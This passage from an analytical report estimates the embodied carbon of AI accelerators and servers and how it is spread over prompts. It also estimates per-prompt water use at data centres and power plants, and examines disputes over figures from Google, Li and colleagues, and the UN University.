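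A full LCA also covers assembly, transport and disposal. For a computer with eight of Google's v5e TPUs, Schneider and colleagues estimate emissions of 747 kilograms for each of the two accelerator trays and 782 for the host tray, or about 2,280 for all three. Transport adds 471 kilograms, largely because Google flies the electronics from Asia to the United States. The total is 344 kilograms per TPU, or about 402 with a share of the data centre's construction. Recycling could offset up to 4 percent of embodied emissions, but the researchers don't subtract this from their estimate.

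### Three inventories and what they measured

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an A100 for *More than Carbon* because they had no manufacturer's records. They weighed the components, dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot sulphuric acid and measured the dies with a caliper. Then they ground up most of the parts and analysed their metal content. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight H100 GPUs. The consultancy WSP carried out that study, and a third party reviewed it.

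| | Schneider and colleagues | Falk and colleagues | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Five TPU models with hosts | One A100 card | Board with eight H100s |
| Measured or supplied | Parts lists, die sizes, failure rates, power use | Weights, die areas, metal content | Materials and factory energy for over 92% of the weight |
| Modelled or assumed | Chip factories, raw materials, construction | Chip factories, air freight, disposal | Chip factories, raw materials, transport of materials |
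| Result | 386–1,101 kg per TPU | 128 kg, or 141 kg with delivery and disposal | 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per GPU |
| Main gaps | Racks, network equipment, storage | Host, informal waste disposal | Host, delivery, disposal |

NVIDIA's 92 percent is measured by weight, so the supplier data could still miss a large share of emissions, because chips weigh little but cause most of them. The company names GPUs, network chips, cooling parts and circuit boards among the components with supplier data. It does not name memory, which contributes 42 percent of total emissions, compared with 25 percent for other chips and 18 percent for cooling parts.

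Outsiders can't fully check any of the three results. Google keeps several die sizes and memory details secret, and NVIDIA publishes only a summary. Falk and colleagues released their teardown data, but they rely on a commercial database whose contents they are not allowed to disclose. They also had no good data on how factories make the A100's voltage regulators, and consider their figure for these a lower bound.

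Their total for the A100 is nevertheless close to Morand and colleagues' 123 kilograms and to the 150 kilograms that Luccioni and colleagues used in their study of BLOOM. Schneider and colleagues found that the 150-kilogram figure was described as "arbitrary" in its original source. According to Morand and colleagues, the A100 teardown study attributes about nine tenths of the emissions from the main chip and memory to the main chip. Morand and colleagues' own formula attributes less than a fifth to it. The match between their totals is therefore weak evidence for either estimate, and an engineer trying to reduce the footprint would start with the main chip under one and the memory under the other.

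Morand and colleagues estimate 225 kilograms for the H100, compared with NVIDIA's 164, and memory accounts for the whole excess. They give 176 kilograms for memory, which at their own rates corresponds to 96 gigabytes, but the GPUs on NVIDIA's board have 80. With 80 gigabytes, their total would be about 197 kilograms. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from their assumption that memory density has not changed since 2015–2021. Newer memory stores more per square centimetre, so this assumption makes the memory footprint too high. Their factory data for the main chip come from an older process with coarser circuits, which makes the main chip's footprint too low.

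### The host and the rest of the computing centre

A figure for the card alone leaves out most of the hardware that serves a prompt. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) starts from NVIDIA's figure of 164 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per card and adds the other equipment. It covers the section of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, where researchers trained the open model Lucie. That section has 1,456 H100 GPUs, four to a host. Each host adds 1,400 kilograms, or 350 per GPU, which is more than twice the figure for the GPU itself.

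| What the figure covers | Source | Embodied emissions per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A100 card at the factory gate | Falk and colleagues | 128 kg |
| H100 with its share of the board | NVIDIA | 164 kg |
| TPU without host, delivered | Schneider and colleagues | 208–585 kg |
| TPU with host and share of the building | Schneider and colleagues | 386–1,101 kg |
| H100 with host | Léobet and colleagues | 514 kg |
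| H100 with host, storage, power supply and cooling | Léobet and colleagues | 1,490 kg |

Even the last row leaves out the building, which is more than 50 years old. The storage is also unusually large for this number of GPUs because a research centre keeps huge datasets, so a chatbot operator's figure would probably be lower. Still, using 164 kilograms for a whole server leaves out at least two thirds of its embodied emissions.

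Newer accelerators have larger footprints. NVIDIA reports 2,274 kilograms for a board with eight B200s, the generation after the H100, or 284 kilograms per GPU. The B200 board's footprint is 73 percent larger than the H100 board's, and memory makes up 49 percent of the B200 total. The B200 board also does more work, so its emissions per calculation are lower.

### Spreading a machine over its prompts

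To get from a machine to a prompt, an accountant divides the embodied emissions by the hours the machine will work, and multiplies by the machine time the prompt takes up:

Embodied emissions per prompt = embodied emissions of the device ÷ (lifetime in hours × utilisation) × device-hours per prompt

Utilisation is the share of its life that the device spends working. The last term accounts for batching. For example, if eight GPUs work for two seconds on a batch of 16 prompts, each prompt uses one GPU-second. Falk and colleagues use the same formula for training runs.

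Suppose an H100 with embodied emissions of 164 kilograms runs continuously for five years.

5 × 8,760 = 43,800 hours

164,000 g ÷ 43,800 = 3.7 g per GPU-hour

3.7 g ÷ 3,600 = 0.001 g, or 1 milligram, per GPU-second

The 300-token answer in the earlier throughput example took 0.13 seconds of an eight-GPU server's time, or about one GPU-second, so its share of the GPUs' embodied emissions is about 1 milligram. Including the host's embodied emissions, at 514 kilograms per GPU, raises the share to 3.4 milligrams. The answer's electricity use, 0.31 Wh, causes 107 milligrams of emissions on a grid that averages 345 grams per kilowatt-hour.

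Five years of nonstop work is an optimistic assumption. The table shows the same 164 kilograms spread over other lifetimes and utilisation levels, in grams per working GPU-hour.

| Lifetime | 100% utilisation | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.2 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The highest value is 13 times the lowest, a wider spread than among all the inventories. Published studies cover much of this range. Falk and colleagues assume three years at full utilisation and get 5.4 grams per GPU-hour. The BLOOM study assumed six years at 85 percent utilisation, which gives about 3.4 grams per GPU-hour, although its figure for the card's embodied emissions was slightly higher than Falk's. Schneider and colleagues also assume six years.

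Léobet and colleagues spread the computing hardware's embodied emissions over ten years, because Jean Zay's operators use machines intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work. If the machines do little in the later years, dividing the emissions by work done rather than evenly over time would assign more of them to the early years, when researchers trained Lucie.

A busy GPU spreads its embodied emissions over more prompts, but Falk and colleagues warn that constant heat can wear it out sooner. Running it less often doesn't necessarily extend its life, because the chip still gets just as hot during each burst of work.

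Utilisation also explains most of the difference between NVIDIA's and Google's figures for embodied emissions per calculation. NVIDIA gives 0.66 grams per 10^18 calculations for the H100 board and 0.50 for the B200 board, while Schneider and colleagues give 38 to 114 grams for Google's TPUs. NVIDIA's figures match four years of nonstop operation at the boards' maximum rated speed, which they reach only with models that have many zero weights. Google counted the calculations its machines actually performed. The v6e, the newest TPU in the study, averaged about a tenth of its rated speed. Google also includes hosts, transport and buildings, but these only about double the v6e's figure. NVIDIA's figures are useful for comparing its own boards, but they would greatly underestimate the footprint of a real service.

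### Hardware's share of the Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues used Schneider and colleagues' results to calculate the 0.010 grams of Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions in the Gemini figure. Nearly all of this comes from hardware, since even Alphabet's whole Scope 1 total would add only about 0.0005 grams.

The 0.010 grams per prompt is consistent with a rough calculation from the TPU data in Google's hardware study. A computer with eight v6e TPUs has embodied emissions of about 5,500 kilograms, or 105 grams an hour over six years. It uses an average of 2.17 kWh an hour, so the embodied emissions are 48 grams per kilowatt-hour. The median prompt uses 0.22 Wh before building overhead, which gives 0.011 grams. The same calculation gives 0.008 to 0.011 grams across the five TPU models.

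Hardware's share of the prompt's total depends heavily on how the accountant counts electricity.

| Electricity method | Electricity | Scope 1 and 3 | Total | Share of Scope 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 345 g/kWh | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.093 g | 11% |
| Market-based, 94 g/kWh | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.033 g | 30% |
| Market-based at Alphabet's 2025 average, 65 g/kWh | 0.016 g | 0.010 g | 0.026 g | 39% |

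Every row describes the same machines. Under market-based accounting, a company that signs more clean-energy contracts raises hardware's share of its reported emissions, even if it buys no more hardware. The market-based rows also mix two methods, because Google gets credit for its contracts while Schneider and colleagues count factory electricity at the producing country's mix. The location-based share of 11 percent is therefore the more consistent comparison.

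Hardware can also dominate the footprint when the grid itself is clean. In the Jean Zay study, French electricity emits 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, and manufacturing accounts for 46 percent of a yearly footprint that also includes small amounts from refrigerant leaks and diesel. On a grid that emits 345 grams, manufacturing the same machines would account for about 5 percent. If the computing hardware lasted five years instead of ten, the French share would rise to about 55 percent.

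The 0.010-gram figure omits some of the equipment the prompt relies on. Schneider and colleagues exclude racks, network equipment, and separate storage and supporting servers. Their embodied totals include buildings, which account for 15 to 20 percent, but Elsworth and colleagues mention only the accelerators and the host's processor and memory. If Elsworth and colleagues left buildings out, including them would raise the figure to about 0.012 grams. The rough check can't show whether they did, because the TPU models differ by more than the buildings would add.

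Embodied emissions per prompt can fall quickly even as the footprint of each machine grows. Elsworth and colleagues report a 36-fold drop in Scope 1 and 3 emissions per median prompt in the year to May 2025, because each prompt used less machine time.

### What Alphabet bought in 2025

Although a hundredth of a gram is tiny, the total emissions from Alphabet's hardware purchases are large. The company's Scope 3 emissions in 2025 were 15.9 million tonnes, according to Ernst & Young's review. Capital goods and the use of sold products, which Alphabet combines into one figure for confidentiality, accounted for 9.0 million tonnes of that. The use of sold products contributes a negligible amount, so nearly all of the 9.0 million tonnes comes from servers, network equipment, buildings and other long-lasting purchases. This is more than three times Alphabet's market-based Scope 2 emissions. The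 company's supply-chain emissions reportedly rose 25 percent in 2025.

The 9.0 million tonnes, like Alphabet's electricity use, cover the whole company, so dividing them by a year's prompts would not give the hardware footprint of one prompt. The GHG Protocol also requires companies to report all of a purchase's embodied emissions in the year they buy it. If a company buys servers with 6,000 tonnes of embodied emissions in its first year and 12,000 in its second, it reports 12,000 tonnes for the second year. An LCA that spreads each purchase over six years would assign 3,000 tonnes to that year, 1,000 from the first purchase and 2,000 from the second.

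Hardware manufacturing makes up a larger share of emissions in a growing company's inventory than in a life-cycle assessment (LCA). Schneider and colleagues found that it accounted for about 32 percent of Google's corporate emissions in 2023 but about 25 percent of an AI machine's life-cycle emissions, both calculated with market-based electricity emissions. The inventory figure is a better measure of what factories emit on a company's behalf in a given year, while the LCA figure is better for assigning emissions to a prompt.

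Morand and colleagues estimate that making all the AI cards NVIDIA sold worldwide in the year to September 2024 caused 0.7 million tonnes of emissions (range 0.4 to 1.1 million). Alphabet alone reported about 13 times as much in the combined category for 2025. Sales grew between the two periods, but the comparison suggests that hosts, storage, networks and buildings account for much more of the emissions than the accelerator cards.

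Alphabet's total is uncertain, however. Alphabet uses life-cycle assessment models for the components with the largest impacts, but for others it multiplies the amount it spent by an emissions rate per dollar or takes a share of the supplier's emissions. When it uses a rate per dollar, a higher component price can raise the estimate even if actual emissions haven't changed. Suppliers and other partners provided the data for only about 7 percent of the capital goods figure.

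### Copper and other metals

Manufacturing accounts for a much larger share of other kinds of environmental damage than of climate impact. Falk and colleagues estimate that making the GPUs used to train GPT-4 in Iowa caused at most about 3 percent of the training's climate impact but 71 percent of its depletion of minerals and metals. LCA practitioners measure depletion by weighting each metal by its scarcity and expressing the total as an equivalent amount of antimony, a fairly rare element.

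The A100's heatsink, which is 98 percent copper, accounts for 80 percent of the card's depletion score, far more than the gold in the circuit board. Analysing the card's actual metal content raised the depletion result by 33 percent, compared with an average increase of 4 percent across all 16 kinds of impact. Estimates for metals are therefore more sensitive than carbon estimates to missing data about materials.

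Morand and colleagues find that metal depletion per card has stayed roughly constant since 2013. Their formula makes this result almost inevitable, because it assigns the same fixed amount to the board and heatsink of every card, and these parts account for nearly all of the estimated depletion. Studies of cards also leave out metal elsewhere in the server. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assesses a model called Moshi, identifies power supplies as another major source of depletion.

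### Sunk emissions and new purchases

Once a server is installed, its operator cannot undo the emissions from making it. These emissions resemble a sunk cost, which a decision-maker should ignore. Scheduling software that chooses between two installed machines should therefore compare only the emissions its choice can change, mainly those from electricity.

Including amortised hardware emissions can lead software to choose the wrong server for a prompt. Suppose an old server needs 0.40 Wh for a prompt and has outlived its amortisation period, so its hardware share is zero. A new server needs 0.25 Wh and has a hardware share of 0.015 grams. On a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the old server's total is 0.020 grams and the new one's is 0.0275. The software would pick the old server because its total is lower. But the emissions from making both servers have already occurred, so this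 choice would only increase power-plant emissions, by 0.0075 grams.

The argument does not justify leaving hardware out of reports. Operators buy servers because they expect prompts, so over several years demand determines how many machines factories make. A report that omitted embodied emissions would count nothing for making those machines, and a company could lower its reported footprint by constantly replacing equipment. Even for scheduling, the argument is weaker at busy times, because moving prompts that can wait from the daily peak to the night may let the operator buy fewer servers.

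Replacing a machine adds the emissions from making the new one, while those from making the old one have already occurred. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) cites research that calculates break-even points for replacing GPU fleets. Schneider and colleagues' data allow a similar calculation for TPUs. A v5e uses 2.16 kWh for 10^18 calculations. A v6e uses 0.86 kWh for the same work, but its embodied emissions add 38 grams. The v6e therefore saves 1.3 kWh, so replacement lowers emissions if the grid emits more than about 29 grams per kWh.

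On a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, keeping the old TPU causes 745 grams of emissions and replacing it causes 335. On the French grid, at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, keeping it causes 47 grams and replacing it causes 57. This assumes that the new TPU runs for six years at the utilisation Google measured. Replacement would reduce emissions on most grids, but on the cleanest ones operators would emit less by keeping working machines longer.

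### Common rules for data-centre equipment

ISO standards for life-cycle assessment leave many choices to the researcher, including the boundary and the database. Industries narrow these choices with product category rules, which set out how to assess one type of product. Schneider and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that Google was sponsoring such rules for computers and laptops. A parallel effort for data-centre equipment was getting under way at the time, they wrote, at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs.

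Participants plan to document how companies now assess equipment and to build adjustable models for common components. They also want to define how accurate and complete the data must be, and to agree on a standard way for suppliers to report their own measurements. The wider effort to write product rules starts with climate impact and leaves other categories, including metal depletion, for later.

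Shared rules could remove some of the differences between the inventories. NVIDIA and Google already use IMEC's factory model and the same two commercial databases, but Falk and colleagues use a different database. A shared rule on whether to include delivery or how to model memory would make their results easier to compare.

Product rules can't determine the per-prompt figure, however, because a manufacturer doesn't know how long a buyer will keep a server or how busy it will be. Varying those two assumptions alone changed the H100's hourly share by a factor of 13. An operator that publishes embodied emissions per prompt would still need to state the lifetime and utilisation it assumed. Elsworth and colleagues give neither for the 0.010-gram figure.

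## Studies of water used on site, at power plants and in manufacturing

Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt covers only water that evaporates at its data centres. Adding the water that power plants consume raises the total to about 0.5 millilitres with French electricity and 1.0 to 1.3 with average US electricity. Much higher published figures, such as a bottle of water for 10 to 50 responses, mostly cover older models or other tasks, or account for hydroelectric dams differently.

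### Withdrawal and consumption

At a data centre, withdrawal (water taken in) and consumption (water not returned) are fairly close. Google consumes about 80 percent of the water it withdraws, so consuming 0.26 millilitres means withdrawing about 0.33 millilitres. Jean Zay, the French supercomputer that Léobet and colleagues studied, withdraws 3,000 cubic metres of municipal water a year and evaporates half of it.

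The gap between withdrawal and consumption is much wider at power plants, because many of them pass river water through once and return nearly all of it. Li and colleagues give US averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. They therefore project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use for consumption unless they specify otherwise. Readers who take that range to mean evaporated water will overestimate evaporation 11-fold.

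Withdrawal measures how much a site depends on a river or aquifer and how much it competes with other users for the water. A power plant may have to cut its output when a river runs low, even if it returns almost all the water it takes. Consumption measures how much less water is left for people downstream, and per-prompt figures are usually based on it.

### How cooling trades water for electricity

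Cooling a data centre takes two steps. Air or liquid first carries heat away from the chips without consuming water. The building then releases the heat outdoors, which many sites do by evaporating water. A "liquid-cooled" or "closed-loop" site may therefore still consume water. Jean Zay circulates warm water past its chips in a closed loop but evaporates 1.5 million litres a year to help cool that loop and other equipment.

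Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres. Li and colleagues write that data centres evaporate roughly 1 to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour of server energy. The top of that range is hard to explain, since evaporating 9 litres would absorb about six times the heat the servers give off.

Cooling towers evaporate water all year. They can reuse the remaining water only 3 to 10 times before discharging it, and they need clean water to prevent clogged pipes and bacterial growth. Nearly 80 percent of the water that Google's own data centres withdrew in 2023 was drinkable.

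Other sites blow outside air through the building and add water only when the air is very dry or hotter than about 29 °C. They usually consume less water over a year than sites with cooling towers, but their demand peaks on the hottest days, when local supplies may already be strained.

Dry coolers need no water but use more electricity. Suppose a site with a cooling tower consumes 120 litres of water and 110 kWh of electricity for every 100 kWh of computing. With dry coolers, it would consume no water but 125 kWh of electricity. If power plants consume 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra 15 kWh would consume 47 litres, so dry cooling would save 73 litres overall. If they consume more than 8 litres per kilowatt-hour, as they do on some grids with many dams, dry cooling would increase total water consumption. It would still help the data centre's neighbours, because the extra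 water would evaporate somewhere else.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, describe a data centre in Texas that consumes no cooling water, so all the water in its operating footprint is used at power plants. They trained the Olmo 3 family of open models mostly on the site's NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The site's PUE is 1.2, compared with Google's average of 1.09.

### Water use per kilowatt-hour at different sites

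The table compares the water usage effectiveness (WUE) of several sites and fleets. The last column shows how much water each value would imply for a prompt that uses 0.22 Wh of computing energy, as the median Gemini prompt does.

| Site or fleet | Date of data | WUE | Cooling water per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas data centre (Morrison and colleagues) | 2026 study | 0 | 0 |
| Jean Zay (Léobet and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.07 | 0.02 mL |
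| French data centres, regulator's survey | 2025 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.06–0.07 mL |
| Microsoft, US average (Li and colleagues) | About 2023 | 0.55 | 0.12 mL |
| Google, worldwide average (Elsworth and colleagues) | 2024 | 1.15 | 0.25 mL |
| Microsoft, Arizona (Li and colleagues) | About 2023 | 1.63 | 0.36 mL |

Jean Zay's figure of 0.07 is slightly too low for this comparison because Léobet and colleagues divide the water by all the site's electricity, including cooling. The ISO/IEC standard divides by computing energy alone, which gives about 0.09. Jean Zay also sends more than a third of its energy to a district heating network as useful heat, so it has less heat to remove by other means.

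Google's average WUE is high for a company with such efficient buildings, but a high WUE and a low PUE can result from the same choice. Elsworth and colleagues explain that Google's data centres often use water for cooling to reduce overhead electricity. Fewer than a third of operators measure WUE, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, so many can't compare the two measures.

### Google's 0.26 millilitres

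Elsworth and colleagues subtract building overhead from the prompt's energy and multiply the rest by WUE:

0.24 Wh − 0.02 Wh = 0.22 Wh

0.22 Wh × 1.15 mL/Wh = 0.25 mL

Rounding can explain the difference from the published 0.26 millilitres. For example, a total of 0.244 Wh would also round to 0.24 but would give 0.26 millilitres.

Google's WUE was 1.15 in both 2023 and 2024, so all the reported improvement in water per prompt comes from lower energy use. By the same method, the May 2024 figure of 7.91 Wh per prompt corresponds to about 8 millilitres of cooling water.

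The 1.15 figure is an annual average for the data centres that support Google's language models. An individual prompt may consume almost no water at an air-cooled site, or considerably more than 0.26 millilitres at a site with cooling towers in summer. Google also funds projects that return water to rivers and aquifers, and aims to replenish 120 percent of what it consumes. The 0.26 millilitre figure is not reduced to account for this water.

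### The bottle of water for 10 to 50 responses

Li and colleagues' estimate adds power-plant water to cooling water. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the researchers assumed 0.004 kWh (4 Wh) of server energy per request. With Microsoft's US averages, including a PUE of 1.17, and an off-site factor of 3.142 litres of power-plant water per kilowatt-hour, the calculation is:

On site: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 2.2 mL

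Off site: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 L/kWh = 14.7 mL

Total: 16.9 mL, or about 30 requests per 500 mL bottle

Power plants account for 87 percent of the total. The researchers repeated the calculation for Microsoft's sites around the world and got 7 millilitres per request in Ireland and 48 in Washington State. A bottle covers about 70 requests in Ireland and about 10 in Washington. They summarised the results as 10 to 50 responses per bottle, although Ireland and Texas fall outside that range.

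The energy used per request is the weakest input. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, but gave no details of how it arrived at that number. Li and colleagues assumed that one request, with a prompt of up to 800 words and a response of 150 to 300 words, uses as much energy as one page. The result, about 0.004 kWh per request, is 17 times the energy of the median Gemini prompt in 2025.

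Li and colleagues call their result conservative and write that true consumption could be several times higher. They cite a study in which the open model Llama 3 70B needed about 10 Wh of server energy for a medium-sized request. Later measurements do not support this for busy services, because the similar Llama 3.1 70B used only 1.72 Wh even without batching.

The bottle estimate is therefore reasonable for an early, inefficient service but poor for current chatbots, and *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* applies it to "medium-length AI responses" in general. The method still works, and only its energy input is out of date. Replacing 4 Wh with Gemini's 0.22 Wh of computing energy, and Microsoft's PUE with Google's, gives about 0.9 millilitres per prompt, or more than 550 prompts per bottle.

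### The Gemini prompt with power-plant water

The off-site factor applies to the full 0.24 Wh, including building overhead. With the French factor of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, which the utility EDF reported for 2024, the calculation is:

0.24 Wh × 0.86 mL/Wh = 0.21 mL

The table repeats the calculation for other grids, adding Google's 0.26 millilitres of cooling water each time. Li and colleagues take their factors from the World Resources Institute (WRI). The higher US average comes from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

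| Electricity supply | Off-site factor | Power-plant water | Total with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, EDF | 0.86 L/kWh | 0.21 mL | 0.47 mL |
| Texas, WRI | 1.29 L/kWh | 0.31 mL | 0.57 mL |
| US average, WRI | 3.14 L/kWh | 0.75 mL | 1.01 mL |
| US average, Lawrence Berkeley | 4.35 L/kWh | 1.04 mL | 1.30 mL |
| Washington State, WRI | 9.50 L/kWh | 2.28 mL | 2.54 mL |

Meta reports 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour for its own data centres worldwide, which would give a total of 1.15 millilitres for a median Gemini prompt. About 1 millilitre is therefore a reasonable estimate for that prompt on average US electricity.

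Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what the water figure includes. At the off-site factor of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, power plants alone would consume 1.1 millilitres to generate that much electricity, so his figure probably covers only cooling at the data centre.

### Why hydroelectric dams make the factors disputed

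Washington's off-site factor is seven times that of Texas mainly because of its hydroelectric dams. Water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams, and WRI counts this loss as water used to generate the dams' electricity.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to assign to hydropower. Many reservoirs also supply farms and cities or prevent floods, so some of the evaporation arguably belongs to those uses. Part of the water would also have evaporated from the river and its banks without the dam. Evaporation depends on the reservoir's surface area and the weather, so generating electricity for one more prompt barely changes it. But leaving evaporation out altogether would make hydropower appear to use almost no water, even where a reservoir built for electricity loses a lot in a dry climate.

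*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University (UNU), uses much higher factors. Its results imply a world average of about 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. It puts Sweden, which gets much of its electricity from dams, 110 percent above that average, at about 21 litres, while WRI's factor for Sweden is 6. Using the UNU factor instead of WRI's therefore more than triples the estimated off-site water use of a prompt in Sweden.

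Hydropower also involves a trade-off between carbon emissions and water use. Aczel and colleagues find that Brazil's electricity causes 77 percent lower carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour than the world average but consumes nearly three times as much water. Assigning most reservoir evaporation to uses other than electricity weakens this trade-off.

The timing of computing can create a similar conflict. Running flexible work at midday, when solar power is plentiful, can cut emissions, but cooling towers evaporate more water in the heat of the day. In a five-day sample from Virginia, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the carbon emissions and water consumption of each kilowatt-hour (a coefficient of 0.06), so scheduling work only to cut emissions may not save water.

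### The UN University's 29 millilitres

The UNU report gives a water footprint of about 29 millilitres for one AI-generated image, not for a text prompt. Aczel and colleagues assume that a typical image takes 2.9 Wh:

2.9 Wh × 9.9 mL/Wh = 29 mL

For text, they assume 0.42 Wh per prompt, the same as Jegham and colleagues' estimate for a short GPT-4o prompt. They give water use only as an annual total of 3.8 billion litres, based on an estimated 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. That is about 4.2 millilitres per prompt, so applying the image figure to text overstates their result about sevenfold.

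The world-average factor is a questionable choice for ChatGPT. According to the same report, nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and US electricity is among the supplies that consume 43 to 66 percent less water per unit of electricity than the world average. With a US factor in that range, the text prompt would consume 1.4 to 2.4 millilitres of water at power plants, and the image 10 to 16.

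The calculation also leaves out cooling water, because the report covers only the footprint of AI's electricity. At Google's WUE, cooling would add about 0.4 millilitres to the text prompt. The UNU estimate is therefore probably too high for water use at power plants that serve US data centres, and incomplete for water use at the data centres themselves. Google's estimate, by contrast, includes cooling water and excludes water used at power plants.

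The energy needed to generate an image is also uncertain. Aczel and colleagues note that some efficient image models use 30 to 45 times less energy than others, so an image from an efficient model could need less water than the text prompt in their study.

### Water for making chips

Chip factories can recycle some of their water, but Li and colleagues cite average recycling rates in Singapore of only 45 percent at wafer plants and 23 percent at semiconductor plants. The wastewater may also contain toxic chemicals, a harm that the number of litres used does not measure.

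Li and colleagues left the water used in manufacturing out of their GPT-3 estimate because public data was lacking, though they think it is likely to be significant. They note that Apple attributes 99 percent of its water footprint to its supply chain. Apple's figure is a poor guide to AI servers, however, because Apple sells most of its devices to other people, while a data-centre operator runs its servers around the clock for years and counts the water used to cool and power them.

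Morrison and colleagues roughly estimate that manufacturing uses 0.003 litres of water per GPU-hour over a four-year life, or about 105 litres per GPU. On that estimate, manufacturing accounts for 40,000 of the 15.9 million litres they attribute to developing Olmo 3, or 0.25 percent. They stress that GPU makers do not disclose the underlying data.

For a 300-token answer that takes one GPU-second, the same rate gives 0.0008 millilitres. The estimate may be much too low, especially if it leaves out memory chips or the host. But even a hundred times as much water would add only 0.08 millilitres, less than a tenth of the Gemini prompt's total when calculated with average US electricity. On present evidence, the water used in manufacturing is a small part of a prompt's footprint and matters more in the places where the factories are.

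### The dispute over "five drops"

When Google published its study in August 2025, it described 0.26 millilitres as about five drops of water. In the study, Elsworth and colleagues wrote that this was orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 millilitres, from a life-cycle assessment by Mistral, and 50 millilitres, from Li and colleagues.

Shaolei Ren, a co-author of the GPT-3 study, told The Verge that Google was hiding critical information and sending the wrong message. According to PC Gamer's *'They’re just hiding the critical information'*, Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao objected that Google had left out power-plant water, compared its figure with estimates that included it, and compared a median with averages.

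At the two US averages, power plants consume three to four times as much water for the prompt as Google's cooling does. The International Energy Agency estimates that indirect sources such as power plants account for 60 percent of data centres' water consumption, which would put the prompt's total at 0.65 millilitres. On these estimates, Google's 0.26 millilitres is between a fifth and two fifths of the total.

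In Google's paper, Elsworth and colleagues count the carbon emissions of the power plants that supply Google, reduced to reflect its clean-energy contracts, but leave out the water those plants use. They justify their measurement boundary by operational control. Google does not run the plants, so operational control can't justify counting their emissions while leaving out their water.

A better defence is that cooling water and power-plant water usually come from different places. Elsworth and colleagues chose consumption as the measure that best represents Google's effect on local water availability. People living next to a data centre also have good reason to want the on-site figure by itself. This supports publishing separate figures for the two kinds of water.

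Ren is also right to object that Google compared its on-site water use with the top of a range that included off-site water. This makes Google's prompt appear to use about 190 times less water. The table compares the same kinds of water, using Li and colleagues' US averages and the same off-site factor for both.

| | GPT-3 request | Median Gemini prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | 2.2 mL | 0.26 mL | 8 |
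| Cooling and power plants | 16.9 mL | 1.0 mL | 17 |

The improvement is about one order of magnitude, not two. It comes almost entirely from the lower energy estimate, since Google's WUE is twice Microsoft's US average.

The objection to the median matters less in this comparison. Li and colleagues' 16.9 millilitres for GPT-3 is an estimate for a single medium-length request, not an average over real traffic. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, the mean energy per prompt was 1.8 times the median. If the same ratio held for Gemini's water use, its average prompt would consume about 1.8 millilitres, still a ninth of the GPT-3 figure.

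The blogger Andy Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, agreed that Google's comparison was misleading but criticised The Verge for never saying how much water was missing. Masley calculated a total of 1.62 millilitres, or about 32 drops, including water used at power plants. This is slightly too high because it starts from 0.3 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh. With 0.24 Wh and the same off-site factor of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, which Masley credits to Lawrence Berkeley, the total is 1.34 millilitres, or 27 drops.

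Masley also argues that Google was not deceptive, because it defines its figure as cooling water. The definition is clear in the body of the paper, but the abstract says only that the prompt "consumes the equivalent of five drops of water", and far more people will see that sentence than the definition.

Masley's main point is that even the wider figure is tiny compared with everyday water use. By Masley's figures, the average American consumes about 1,600 litres of water a day through food, energy and home life. A hundred median prompts at 1.34 millilitres each use 0.13 litres, or less than 0.01 percent of that. Even at UNU's world-average factor, the share would be under 0.02 percent. For ordinary text prompts, Masley's conclusion holds under every off-site factor discussed here.

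Masley's comparison with a shower is less sound. It equates one second of showering with 97 prompts, but most shower water returns to the local system, while the prompt's water evaporates. The 1,600 litres is a better comparison because it includes only water that people consume from rivers, lakes and aquifers.

The argument also weakens for heavy users of agents. Luo and colleagues' programming agent used 830 Wh per task on a server running nothing else. At the same water rates, that is about 5 litres per task, so ten tasks a day would equal 3 percent of the average American's water consumption. A busy commercial service would use much less per task, but the median chat prompt is a poor guide to how much water agents use.

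A small footprint per person is also a poor guide to the effect on a particular town. According to Aczel and colleagues, Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit to use 5.5 million cubic metres of water a year, or about 15 million litres a day. Microsoft's complex in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. These sites also do work unrelated to AI. Their neighbours are concerned about how much water the whole site takes from the local supply, which a figure per prompt does not measure.

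### A litre in a dry basin

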